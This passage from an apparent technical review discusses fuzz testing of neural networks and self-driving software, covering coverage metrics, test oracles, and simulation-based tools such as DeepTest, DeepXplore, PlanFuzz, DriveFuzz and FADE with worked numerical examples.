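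Guo and colleagues summarise several studies that tried to separate these effects. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of errors on natural images. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the adversarial methods used to make them. Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Neuron-based coverage did not increase with the share of errors, but it did increase with the number of classes in the set, especially when there were few classes. It therefore seems to measure some kind of variety without indicating where the model fails.

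Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) asked whether neuron coverage was a meaningful target for generating tests. They judged the tests by how well they found errors, whether the images still looked natural, and whether the model's answers covered a range of classes. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the findings cast doubt on neuron coverage as a target and suggested that increasing it could worsen other properties of the tests.

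The measure of range in that study is output impartiality. It is the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ p × ln p, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes, where p is each class's share of the predictions. For a digit classifier, it is 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all ten digits and 0 if they are all the same. If half are "3" and half are "8", it is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. A low value can mean that a fuzzer has found many ways to cause the same wrong answer.

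Yang and colleagues (2020) also compared coverage-guided fuzzers with gradient-based attacks, which aim directly at errors, and the attacks found more errors. The comparison is slightly unfair to fuzzing, because fuzzers are supposed to find varied failures, not just many. But a tester who uses coverage for variety has to show that the failures are more varied.

### Newer coverage measures

One response is to measure the distribution of activations across whole layers. NeuraL Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tracks how much each neuron's activation varies across the tests and how pairs of neurons in a layer vary together. In the toy network, neuron 1 tends to be high when neuron 2 is low, and this measure includes that relationship, which neuron coverage leaves out. It also doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of sections. The dispute has continued, and *Revisiting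 "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of NeuraL Coverage.

Other measures focus on neurons that matter for the model's decision. DeepImportance uses an explanation method to find these neurons, groups their activations on the training data into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach. For controllers that run continuously, FalsifyAI counts neurons that stay active for a set length of time. This measure could distinguish a detector that reacts to a single bad frame from one that stays in an unusual state for 30 frames.

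Guo and colleagues found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing by May 2025, but they think the effect of coverage guidance on test generation has not been explored enough. They counted 36 studies on generating tests that reported the number or share of errors found, but only 8 that examined what the coverage guidance itself contributed.

Most of the evidence also comes from small image classifiers. LeNet, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s, appears in 50 of the 89 papers in the survey, while transformers, the type of network behind language models, have received little attention. The negative results may not fully apply to a modern camera-LiDAR detector, but there is no good reason to assume that coverage works better there. Coverage shouldn't serve as a measure of safety or a rule for when to stop testing, but it may still be useful as feedback if it beats random search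 on the model being tested.

### Output change, uncertainty and surprise

The simplest alternative is to measure how the output changes. The fuzzer can keep inputs that lower the detector's confidence in the truck, move the truck's box, or change the box's size. This requires no access to the model's internals, and the measurement is clearly related to the failure. However, the search tends to find one kind of failure, so it needs another source of variety, such as a limit on the number of tests per seed. In a simulator, the fuzzer can also measure how close the car comes to a collision.

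Uncertainty feedback favours inputs on which the model hesitates between answers. A common measure is again entropy, this time of the probabilities for a single input, in bits: −Σ p × log₂ p. Suppose the model has to choose between "vehicle" and "no vehicle":

| Probability of "vehicle" | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.37 bits |
| 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.02 | 0.14 bits |

If the truck is really there, the last row shows the most dangerous result, yet it has the lowest entropy. A fuzzer that keeps only uncertain inputs will find the border between right and wrong answers but may discard the confident mistakes beyond it. The fuzzer should therefore save every failure separately, whatever its entropy.

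*TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues) combines entropy with the model's error on the input and how sharply that error responds to small changes in the pixels. The error term rises as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, which partly corrects the problem in the table. But the method needs the correct label and access to the model's gradients.

Surprise measures how far an input's activations are from those on the training data, whereas TensorFuzz compares an input with earlier tests. A tester can divide the range of surprise values into equal buckets and count how many contain at least one test input. With ten buckets between 0 and 2, inputs with surprise values of 0.15, 0.18 and 1.3 fall into only two buckets, so coverage is 20%.

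The evidence for surprise is better than for neuron coverage, but still mixed. Yan and colleagues found that surprise coverage rose with the share of errors in test sets of equal size. Wang and colleagues (2024) found it a better indicator of natural errors than neuron-based measures. But both teams found that it was not very sensitive to the number of classes in the tests, so it can fail to reveal a lack of variety. Surprise also cannot distinguish an overturned truck from an image of static, since both may be very different from the training data. The physical limits on mutation therefore have to exclude the static.

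These scores can also mislead when much of the test data differs from the training data, and road testers often look for such data. Dai and colleagues cite work in which even well-designed test selection methods did worse than random selection when 70% of the data came from outside the training distribution.

### Testing many images at once

A fuzzer can also improve by running more tests in the same time. Graphics processors can run many images through a network together, with nearly the same fixed overhead as for one. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) extended this batching to the whole fuzzing loop. Its fuzzer selects, mutates, checks and scores a batch of images with operations on large arrays, instead of handling each image in turn.

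Every test starts with an image, a permitted range for each pixel and the rule that the predicted class must stay the same. The fuzzer can scale its changes to each pixel's range. For example, if a sky pixel may vary over 80 brightness levels and a truck pixel over only 8, a scale factor of 0.1 gives steps of 8 levels for the sky and 0.8 for the truck. If the fuzzer instead used a tenth of the average range for every pixel, each step would be 4.4 levels in an image with equal numbers of sky and truck pixels, which is more than half the truck pixel's range.

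The table compares this version with a loop that handles one image at a time. A violation is an image altered within the permitted ranges that the model misclassifies.

| Image set | Altered images per second, one at a time / batch | Violations, one at a time / batch | Neuron coverage, one at a time / batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 80 / 418 | 19,229 / 75,208 | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 15 / 524 | 14,562 / 61,527 | 57% / 64% |
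| TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs) | 11 / 431 | 16,890 / 25,274 | 59% / 70% |

The speedup ranges from about 5 to 40 times. On traffic signs, both methods covered every neuron, yet one found four times as many violations, which is further evidence that neuron coverage is a poor indicator of errors.

The violation counts, however, mostly reflect the batch fuzzer's speed and are a poor measure of how many different weaknesses it found. At 418 images a second for 60 seconds on each of the three traffic-sign networks, it would make about 75,200 images. That is almost exactly the number of violations in the table, so nearly every image apparently counted as a violation. This is probably because the fuzzer puts violating images back into its corpus and gives them ten times the weight of images that only increase coverage. It can then make thousands of variations of a mistake it has already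 found, whereas DeepHunter sets failed images aside.

Zhang and Sui wrote the slower loop themselves and did not run DeepHunter or TensorFuzz. They present DeepHunter as an example of one-at-a-time fuzzing, but the DeepHunter paper describes running whole batches through the network. TensorFuzz also evaluates inputs in batches, though it handles mutation and feedback less efficiently. The speedup over existing tools may therefore be well below 40 times.

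Scaling the steps for each pixel separately made little difference at the default settings. It helped most on TinyImageNet with small scale factors, where it raised violations by 27% and 38%. Larger batches produced more violations in total but fewer per starting image, because each image went through fewer rounds of mutation in the same time.

The networks were small classifiers, and the largest images had 64 × 64 pixels. A 1920 × 1080 camera frame has about 500 times as many pixels, so a processor's memory would hold far fewer frames at once. Batching still suits tests of a car's detector on recorded frames, since every test uses the same model. It will help much less in a full driving simulation, where the simulator may take most of the time.

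### When random search is enough

A faster loop also makes random search faster, so random search remains the baseline that any kind of feedback has to beat. A fair comparison gives both methods the same seeds, mutations, physical limits and computing time, and repeats each several times. Equal time matters because collecting feedback slows testing. If a guided fuzzer runs 100 tests a second and random search runs 500, the guided fuzzer has to find five times as many distinct failures per test to match random search.

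Random search is often the better choice when failures are common. If 1% of random foggy images make the detector miss the truck, 300 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Setting up coverage feedback would probably take longer than running those tests. Random search also makes sense when the tester cannot see inside the model or when the feedback has stopped changing.

To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs random sampling, because a guided fuzzer, like a set of near-miss seeds, concentrates on difficult inputs. For example, the tester can estimate how often the detector fails in simulated fog by drawing fog densities at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the car's routes.

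Guidance is more useful when failures are rare, each test is slow, and some measurement changes gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. Suppose one random input in 10 million causes a particular failure. At 400 images a second, random search would take about seven hours on average to find it, which may be acceptable. At 30 seconds per simulated drive, it would take more than nine years, so even imperfect feedback is worth trying. Part of the testing time, perhaps a fifth, should still go to random tests, because they can find failures that the feedback leads away from and show whether the guidance is worth using.

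## Deciding which outputs are dangerous

A fuzzer needs an oracle to decide which results are failures, whether it searches at random or with feedback. Of the 125 fuzzing studies in the August 2026 survey, 44 checked results against a stated rule, 35 compared two or more systems, 26 looked for crashes or exceptions, and 25 looked for unexpected changes in the output. Some used more than one of these checks. A driving test can also combine them, starting with those that need the least computation.

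### Crashes, missed deadlines and impossible values

Checking for crashes and hangs rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses every wrong output from a program that keeps running. Adding a deadline for each frame catches some of these errors. The example car's detector has to finish each frame before the next one arrives 100 ms later. Suppose image noise slows it to 130 ms per frame, and the software queues new frames instead of dropping old ones. The delay grows by 30 ms with each frame. After 20 frames, the planner is using data 0.6 s older than normal, and the stopped truck is 9 m closer than it seems.

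Noise can plausibly cause such a slowdown. Many detectors propose overlapping boxes and then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. A thousand boxes make about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million.

Deadline checks raise false alarms, mostly because of the test setup. A workstation may be slower than the car's processor, and tools such as AddressSanitizer slow the program further. Testers should measure timing separately, on the car's hardware, and repeat any slow run.

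The next check is for impossible outputs. Every number should be finite, every confidence should lie between 0 and 1, and every box should have a positive width. These rules catch NaNs, corrupted memory and some mistakes with units, but they miss an empty list of objects.

False alarms occur when a rule describes what is usual instead of what is possible. For example, a tester might flag any object that seems to move faster than 70 m/s. After the five-frame LiDAR freeze described earlier, the truck appears to jump forward at 90 m/s, so the rule flags the first correct frame after the fault, having accepted the five stale frames before it.

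### Comparing a model with itself

A metamorphic relation can catch plausible mistakes. *DeepRoad* (2018), an early work on testing steering models, gives the general form:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

Here p is the program, i is an input, f is the change to the input, and g is the change that should result in the output. For the sine function, reversing the sign of the input should reverse the sign of the output. For a vehicle detector, moving the truck 2 m to the left should move its box 2 m to the left. If f adds light rain, g leaves the detector's output unchanged.

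The main weakness is that a model can satisfy the relation by making the same mistake on both inputs, such as missing the truck in both the clean image and the rainy one. The test also raises false alarms when the relation itself is wrong. Mirroring a road image should reverse the steering angle on an empty bend, but it also moves the car to the wrong side of the road, so the reversed angle may not be correct near a junction.

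*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to three steering models that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online education company Udacity. The models converted camera images into steering angles and did not control the brakes. The fuzzer altered the images with blur, fog, rain, small rotations and similar changes that should barely change the correct steering angle.

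"Almost" needs a number, because a car can follow the same road safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues accepted an output if

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ is the recorded human angle for the original image, θ′ is the model's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. The angles are scaled so that 25°, the maximum, equals 1.

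One of the models, Chauffeur, had a listed MSE of 0.06. With λ = 1, the largest accepted error is √0.06, or about 0.245, which is 6.1°. The table shows this limit for four values of λ, along with the number of failures reported across all three models:

| λ | Largest accepted error (Chauffeur) | Reports: simple changes | Reports: rain | Reports: fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
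| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reports for λ = 5 by hand, including 820 from a search that combined several changes. They judged 130 of them, or about 2%, to be false alarms. That rate is low, but they made the judgements themselves and called them subjective. Raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 5 removed more than 23,000 reports for simple changes, and they did not measure how many of those were real faults.

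Many of these outputs were probably dangerous. Suppose the car has 2.8 m between its axles and is driving at 15 m/s. If its front wheels point 6.1° off course for one second, it moves about 4 m sideways, which is more than a typical lane width. An error of 13.7° would require a tighter turn than the tyres could hold at that speed. These figures assume that the listed 0.06 is a mean squared error, as the paper labels it, and that the error lasts for ten frames, since an error in a single frame would move the car much less.

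The formula also compares the model's angle on the altered image with the human's angle instead of the model's angle on the clean image, so it can flag small changes and miss large ones. Suppose the human drove straight ahead. If the model steers 7° right on the clean image and 7.5° right in rain, the formula with λ = 1 reports a failure, though the rain changed the angle by only 0.5°. If the model steers 10° left on the clean image and 10° right in rain, the formula with λ = 5 accepts the result, though the rain changed the angle by 20°. Limiting the difference between the model's two angles would handle both cases better.

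A second filter may have hidden some systematic faults. For simple changes, Tian and colleagues counted failures only if the change left the model's average error close to its original value. They did this because a large rotation can change the correct steering angle. But if a moderate change in brightness makes a model steer badly on nearly every image, its average error rises sharply and the filter discards all those failures.

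*DeepTest* is now mainly of historical interest. It judged each steering angle separately, while later system-level fuzzers use the angles to steer a simulated car and check where it goes. Metamorphic relations remain useful for testing individual components, as in the test of Apollo with stray LiDAR points. Only 3 of the 125 studies in the 2026 survey used metamorphic testing as a main technique, though many others include such relations among their rules.

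### Comparing several models

A tester can also run different models on the same input and look for disagreement. In 2017, *DeepXplore* combined this oracle with a search:

1. Choose a seed on which all the models agree. For example, they might all recognise a vehicle.
2. Pick one of the models at random.
3. Use the models' gradients to find a change that lowers this model's score for "vehicle" while keeping the other scores high.
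4. Restrict the change to something a camera might record, such as a darker image, a covered rectangle or small black patches of dirt.
5. Repeat the change in small steps until the chosen model disagrees with the others.

Step 3 tries to maximise

(sum of the other models' scores) − λ₁ × (the chosen model's score) + λ₂ × (the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The last term is the neuron coverage discussed earlier. Suppose we leave it out and set λ₁ to 1. If the other two models give scores of 0.95 and 0.90 and the chosen one gives 0.93, the total is 0.92. If darkening the image changes these scores to 0.92, 0.88 and 0.30, the total rises to 1.50, and the chosen model no longer recognises the vehicle.

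For the three steering models in the experiments, the search found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 inputs that caused disagreement, using 2,000 random seeds for each model. In one case, a model correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a mistake they all share. The paper acknowledged this but considered shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their models independently. However, its own three steering models were not very independent, since all were variants of one Nvidia design trained on the same recordings.

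Detectors trained on the same data may fail on the same inputs. Suppose three detectors each miss a stopped truck in 1% of frames. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it in only one frame in a million. But if their shared training data contained no overturned trucks, all three may miss every overturned truck, and an oracle that compares their outputs would report nothing.

Very similar models also make the search slow. In a test with digit classifiers, the search found a disagreement in 257 steps on average when the models' training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images. When they differed by one image, it found none within 1,000 steps.

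A disagreement between models can be a false alarm, because two different answers may both be acceptable, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Even when one answer is wrong, the disagreement doesn't show which one. A majority vote is a reasonable guess, and *DeepXplore* used it to label new training images. But if one detector finds a truck through haze and two miss it, the vote will mark the correct detection as an error.

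Of the 125 studies in the 2026 survey, 62 used rules or constraints as their oracle, while 14 built it from several models. A comparison is more convincing when one side is a trusted reference, so testers compare a compiled model with the original, or a driving system that has a sensor fault with the same system without the fault.

### From a wrong output to a dangerous one

Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a deviation between a model's output and the expected result. This definition is suitable for testing a model, but it leaves out the consequences of the error. An ordinary detection score may count a missed parked car 15 m behind the self-driving car the same as a missed truck 40 m ahead, even though only the missed truck changes what the self-driving car should do next.

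The most direct remedy is to check a driving safety rule. A collision is the obvious breach, but a useful rule gives earlier warning. For example, a car approaching a stopped obstacle without braking should keep a distance of at least

v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the braking it can achieve. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the minimum is about 26 m. If the car is still driving at 15 m/s when the truck is 20 m away, it has broken the rule, whatever its detector reported.

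A rule like this catches failures from any cause, including several small errors that add up. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for the corrupted image, because the simulator already has the truck's position. The rule misses dangers that nobody wrote into it. It also misses errors that cause no harm only by luck, such as when the detector loses the truck but the car happens to change lanes. It can raise a false alarm if another vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead, because the car then breaks the distance rule even if its software made no mistake.

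Such tests require a simulation, which may take 30 seconds, while running a detector takes a few milliseconds. A planning-weighted measure is a faster compromise. It runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reported, then scores the difference between the two plans.

One established version, planning KL-divergence (PKL), dates from 2020. It needs a planner that gives a probability for each position the car might occupy at each future moment. For one such moment, the formula is

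Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability of position x with the true objects, and q(x) is the probability with the detector's objects. The full measure adds up the results over the next few seconds.

To simplify, suppose there are only two possible positions: stopped or still driving.

| Detector's error | Chance of stopping with the true objects | Chance of stopping with the detector's objects | Score |
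|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a parked car behind | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Puts the truck 2 m too far away | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Misses the truck | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2.91 |
| Reports a phantom obstacle on an empty road | 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

The measure correctly gives no weight to the car behind and a great deal to the truck. But the phantom obstacle scores the same as the missed truck, because the formula measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm results. The score also depends on the planner, so failing to detect a pedestrian at the kerb scores zero if the planner doesn't take pedestrians there into account. A planning-weighted score is therefore a good way to rank errors for closer study, but it can't replace a safety rule.

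### When the car stops for no reason

Oracles have to detect needless braking and failure to move as well as collisions, because a car that never moves will pass every collision test. These failures can also be dangerous, for example when a car stops suddenly on a motorway exit or blocks the road in front of a fire station.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a fuzzer that tests the part of self-driving software that makes decisions such as stopping, continuing or changing lanes. The paper assumes that perception is correct and that an attacker can add only ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car.

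The difficult part is deciding when stopping is unreasonable. Wan and colleagues solved this with planning invariants, which specify what the car should do in a given driving situation as long as the surrounding objects stay within set limits. For example, a car following a lane should keep going if every object is stationary and outside that lane. They wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, parking and several kinds of junction.

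PlanFuzz places objects at random and then moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position. For instance, it moves a box that lands in the lane to just outside it. It then gives vehicles and pedestrians speeds and paths that keep them out of the car's way, so any stop that follows counts as a failure.

A planner's output gives the search very little guidance, because it stays at "continue" until it becomes "stop". PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code is to changing its decision. Before testing, it finds the comparisons in the planner's code that lead to a stop. During each test, it records how far the compared numbers are from changing the result.

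One of the faults in Apollo shows how this works. Apollo added a safety margin of 0.4 m to every stationary obstacle, then checked whether the remaining width was at least 2.11 m, the width of the car. Suppose a lane is 2.7 m wide, the minimum width in cities according to Wan and colleagues, and there is a box on each side:

| Distance of each box outside the lane | Width Apollo considers free | Width to spare | Decision |
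|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 2.50 m | 0.39 m | Continue |
| 0.15 m | 2.20 m | 0.09 m | Continue |
| 0.10 m | 2.10 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

The first two tests produce the same decision, but the spare width falls from 0.39 m to 0.09 m, so the fuzzer keeps the second test and moves the boxes a little closer. In the third test, the car stops permanently even though the lane is empty. This can happen even when the boxes are staggered along the road, by up to 5 m in the latest Apollo version the researchers examined.

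Wan and colleagues tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, starting from nearly 12,000 simulated driving situations. They found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, at least one in each planner. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. A manual check found no false alarms. When they replaced individual parts of the method with simpler ones, the search took more than 3.5 times as long on average or failed to find the vulnerability.

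They also staged three attacks using a simulator and data recorded from real vehicles. In two of them, boxes or parked bicycles beside the road made the car stop, once on an empty street and once in front of an empty junction. In the third, a vehicle simply following the car made it give up a lane change it needed to make.

Something similar may have happened on a real road. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones even though they were not blocking its way. Remote operators intervened twice and made matters worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes. The car's display showed the surrounding objects correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo had not published a cause.

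Setting up PlanFuzz took under an hour for a researcher who already knew the planning code, but it needs the source code and a planner with comparisons to measure. It would need changes to work on a large network that plans and perceives at once, although the invariants would still apply. The invariants are also deliberately cautious. Their limits exclude obstacles that protrude into the lane, so PlanFuzz would not report a car that waits forever behind a badly parked van, even though that car may be just as stuck.

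Fixing a needless stop can make a collision more likely. Cutting Apollo's margin from 0.4 m to 0.29 m would leave 2.12 m between two boxes at the very edge of the lane, just enough for the car to continue, but it would also let the car pass closer to every real obstacle. Any such fix therefore has to pass the collision tests again, and a smaller margin may be acceptable only at low speed.

### Six outputs for one stopped truck

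To combine these oracles, a tester can assign each failure to a severity class:

- **Harmless:** the car does what it would have done with clean data.
- **Minor:** the car loses time or comfort but can still stop safely.
- **Serious:** someone could be hurt if another road user reacts slowly.
- **Critical:** the car will collide unless another component intervenes.

Suppose a corrupted frame arrives when the truck is 40 m ahead and the car is driving at 15 m/s. The car needs 19 m to stop on a dry road, so it has 14 frames in which to start braking. In the table, the fault is assumed to continue in later frames unless the last column gives a different duration.

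| Output | Class | Reason | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection at 40 m | Harmless | Gentle braking at 2.8 m/s² is enough. | Critical if the tracker also gives the truck a speed of 15 m/s, because the planner may treat it as moving traffic. |
| Late detection: the truck first appears at 25 m | Minor | The car has to brake at 4.5 m/s², which is uncomfortable but possible. | Critical on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², where the car would hit the truck at 5 m/s (18 km/h). |
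| Truck missed | Critical | The car has no reason to brake and passes the last safe braking point. | Harmless if the fault lasts one or two frames and the tracker remembers the truck. Minor if another sensor triggers the brakes in time. |
| Phantom obstacle 20 m ahead | Serious | The car brakes twice as hard as it needs to and stops well before the truck. | Minor if the road behind is empty. Critical if a driver who takes 1.5 s to react is less than about 22 m behind. |
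| NaN distance | Critical | The NaN can keep a braking rule from triggering and can persist after the fault ends. | Minor if the software rejects the value and slows down using the camera's estimate. |
| "Sensor not trusted" | Minor | The car slows down and loses time. At 10 m/s, it needs only about 8 m to stop. | Critical if no component acts on the message. Serious if the car responds with a sudden stop in traffic. |

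The same output can belong to several classes, so the fuzzer should store the speed, distance, road condition, following traffic and duration of the fault with every failure. It can assign some classes, such as late detection, directly from those values. Others depend on behavior such as whether the tracker retains the truck or whether any component acts on a warning, and the tester has to run the whole driving system to check this.

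## Fuzzing a whole driving system in simulation

Testing a whole driving system requires a closed loop, in which the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. Testers usually use a simulator for this. A recorded drive can't supply the sensor data, because if the car in the test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the next recorded frame shows the road from the wrong place.

### A run with the fault and a run without it

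The simulator stores the position and speed of every object, computes what the camera and LiDAR would record, and sends those images and scans to the driving system. The driving system returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator moves the car accordingly and produces the next images and scans.

To test a sensor fault, the tester adds a fault injector between the simulated sensors and the driving system. It takes each frame, applies a mutation such as a crack across the lens, and passes the frame on. One test then takes five steps:

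1. Run the scenario without the fault. The frames should still pass through the injector, so that any delay it adds affects both runs.
2. If the car breaks a safety rule in this reference run, log an existing bug and choose another scenario.
3. Reset the simulator and the driving system, including everything the tracker remembers.
4. Run the same scenario with the fault.
5. Compare the two runs.

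For the car approaching the stopped truck, the comparison could come out like this:

| Without the fault | With the fault | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the truck | Hits the truck | The fault probably caused the collision |
| Stops 5 m behind the truck | Stops 1 m behind the truck | No failure, but a good input to mutate further |
| Hits the truck | Hits the truck | The system has a bug that doesn't need the fault |
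| Hits the truck | Stops behind the truck | The system has the same bug, and the fault happened to hide it |

Without the reference run, a tester would blame the fault for the collision in the third row.

### Altering the traffic instead

A fuzzer can also leave the sensor data alone and alter the scene. In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, varied the speeds and lane changes of the vehicles around a simulated car running Apollo. Their feedback is a "safety potential":

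δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. If comfortable braking means 3 m/s², the example car needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. So δ is 2.5 m when the truck is 40 m away and −2.5 m when it is 35 m away.

AV-FUZZER searches for traffic that makes δ small, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the best tests so far. When it finds a near miss, a second fuzzer tries small variations of that test. When the search stops making progress, it restarts from traffic that differs as much as possible from what it has already tried. AV-FUZZER found 13 crash scenarios of five types and took 20 hours to find all five types. In the same search time, random fuzzing found one crash scenario, and adaptive stress testing, an existing method, found five crash scenarios.

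Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, varied much more of the scene, including the route, the weather, pedestrians and invisible slippery patches. When a drive ends without a violation, their fuzzer scores it by

−(frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning or skidding + c / smallest distance to another road user)

where c is a constant that the tester chooses. It mutates the drive with the lowest score further. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² is just hard enough to count, so a car that correctly brakes for the truck also gets a low score. That's acceptable for feedback, which only has to lead the search towards difficult situations, but it would make a bad oracle.

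DriveFuzz found 34 bugs in about a week, 33 of them new. Eighteen were in Autoware, 13 were in Behavior Agent, a driving system that comes with the CARLA simulator, and three were in CARLA itself. One of the Autoware bugs shows why it helps to test the whole system. The perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the car's centre, and neither it nor the planner allowed for the car's size. As the car turned, its bumper hit an obstacle that the software had correctly detected. This happened only if the obstacle stood within a 66 cm range of positions. A test of the perception software alone might well have missed this bug.

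The evidence that feedback helps is weaker than the evidence that the fuzzer finds bugs. In three six-hour runs on Autoware with feedback and three without, the fuzzer observed an average of 19 misbehaviours with feedback and 10 without. But three bugs caused all the misbehaviours it found with feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback helps it find more bugs.

Altering the scene keeps the camera and LiDAR data consistent, because the simulator derives both from the same objects. But the correct behaviour changes with the scene, and the tester has to decide who is to blame for a crash. AV-FUZZER counts only crashes in which the tested car failed to keep its distance or give way. By contrast, four of the DriveFuzz bugs are failures to avoid a vehicle or pedestrian approaching from the side or from behind, which many people would blame on the other party.

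In a sensor-fault test, the faulty run and the reference run start with the same road and traffic, so the reference run shows that the car could have driven safely. A scene fuzzer misses the effects of a loose LiDAR, and a fault injector with a fixed set of scenes misses a planner that ignores vehicles that cut in.

### Points in an empty lane

FuzzSense, by Roberts and colleagues, is a simple example of sensor fuzzing. It adds a flat mask of points to the LiDAR data. The tester sets the mask's centre and distance and the number and spread of its points, and the fuzzer scatters the points around the centre at random. It applies the same mask to every frame of a drive and changes it only between drives.

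They tested it on Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in a simulated city. This set-up used only LiDAR to detect obstacles. They describe three placements:

- With the points about 30 m ahead at the right edge of the lane, the car showed no unsafe change in behaviour.
- With the points at the same distance in the middle of its path, the car treated them as an obstacle and planned to slow down.
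- With the points close to the car and across its path, it braked, found no way round them and stayed where it was.

Roberts and colleagues state that the test is not a statistical evaluation, and they give no failure rate. The test shows that added points can stop the car, but not how often this happens or how few points it takes.

Braking may have been the right decision, although the paper describes it as a vulnerability. A real obstacle in the lane also produces a dense group of points, and the software had no camera image to contradict them. A system that ignored these points might also ignore a real truck.

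There are two better arguments for calling it a fault. FuzzSense places its points without taking the rest of the scan into account, so the road behind the mask apparently stays visible, whereas a solid wall would hide it. The mask also keeps a fixed distance from the sensor, so this "wall" moves with the car. Software that compared successive scans could detect both problems.

A fairer experiment would use two tests. The first adds the thin, scattered points that a LiDAR records in road spray, and the car should keep driving, perhaps more slowly. The second adds the same number of points in the shape of a solid box that stays in one place on the road, and removes all the points behind it. In this test the car should stop. Developers who had only the spray test could pass it by filtering out small groups of points, which might also remove the points from a pedestrian.

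### FADE: 24 sensor faults in Apollo

Tian and colleagues built a much more thorough test called FADE, which covers 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. Some affect the sensor itself, such as a cracked lens or a LiDAR turned by a bump. Others come from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or another car's laser.

Tian and colleagues consider simultaneous faults rare, so FADE combines a camera fault with a LiDAR fault only if they have the same cause, such as a strong light that dazzles both sensors. This saves time but leaves out independent faults that happen to overlap.

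For each fault, FADE generates 100 scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections. Other road users have to start within range of the car's sensors and share a stretch of road with it, so that they are likely to affect its driving. If Apollo completes a scenario safely without the fault, FADE searches for a harmful version of the fault:

1. It creates four random variants. For a turned LiDAR, these would differ in the angles of rotation.
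2. It runs the scenario with each variant and compares the result with the reference run.
3. It gives each variant two scores, one for added risk and one for deviation from the reference path.
4. It keeps the best variants. With two scores, that means those that no other variant beats on both.
5. It makes new variants by exchanging parameters between two of the survivors and by changing single parameters by random amounts.
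6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the best four variants have stayed the same for three rounds.

The added risk is the lowest time to collision without the fault minus the lowest time to collision with it. In its simplest form, the time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² in both runs, but starts 30 m from the truck without the fault and 21 m from it with the fault. The lowest times to collision are 1.94 s and 0.87 s, so the added risk is 1.07 s. (FADE's own formula adds the relative speed divided by the relative acceleration. That term is undefined when a car approaches a stopped truck at a steady speed, so the working code presumably handles this case separately.)

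The path deviation is the sum of the distances between the two cars' positions at each recorded moment. In this example, the car with the fault stops 9 m farther along the road, so each recorded moment after both cars have stopped adds 9 m to the sum.

Tian and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times. These are some of the average numbers of violations:

| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
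|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Sensor turned | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from a faulty processor | 33.3 | Sensor shifted | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Rain, snow or mud on the cover | 85.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Another car's laser | 78.6 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Camera turned | 0.6 | Missing beams | 60.8 |
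| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |

FADE attributes violations in a scenario to a fault only if more than five variants of that fault fail in the scenario. None of the counts exceeds 100, so they are probably numbers of scenarios out of 100.

The clearest result is that turning the LiDAR nearly always caused a violation, while turning the camera almost never did. Tian and colleagues say this is because Apollo locates obstacles with LiDAR and uses the camera mainly to help identify them. If the LiDAR turns, the measured position of every obstacle shifts, and the fusion software can't correct the error from the camera image. This gives engineers working on Apollo a good reason to monitor the LiDAR's mounting closely.

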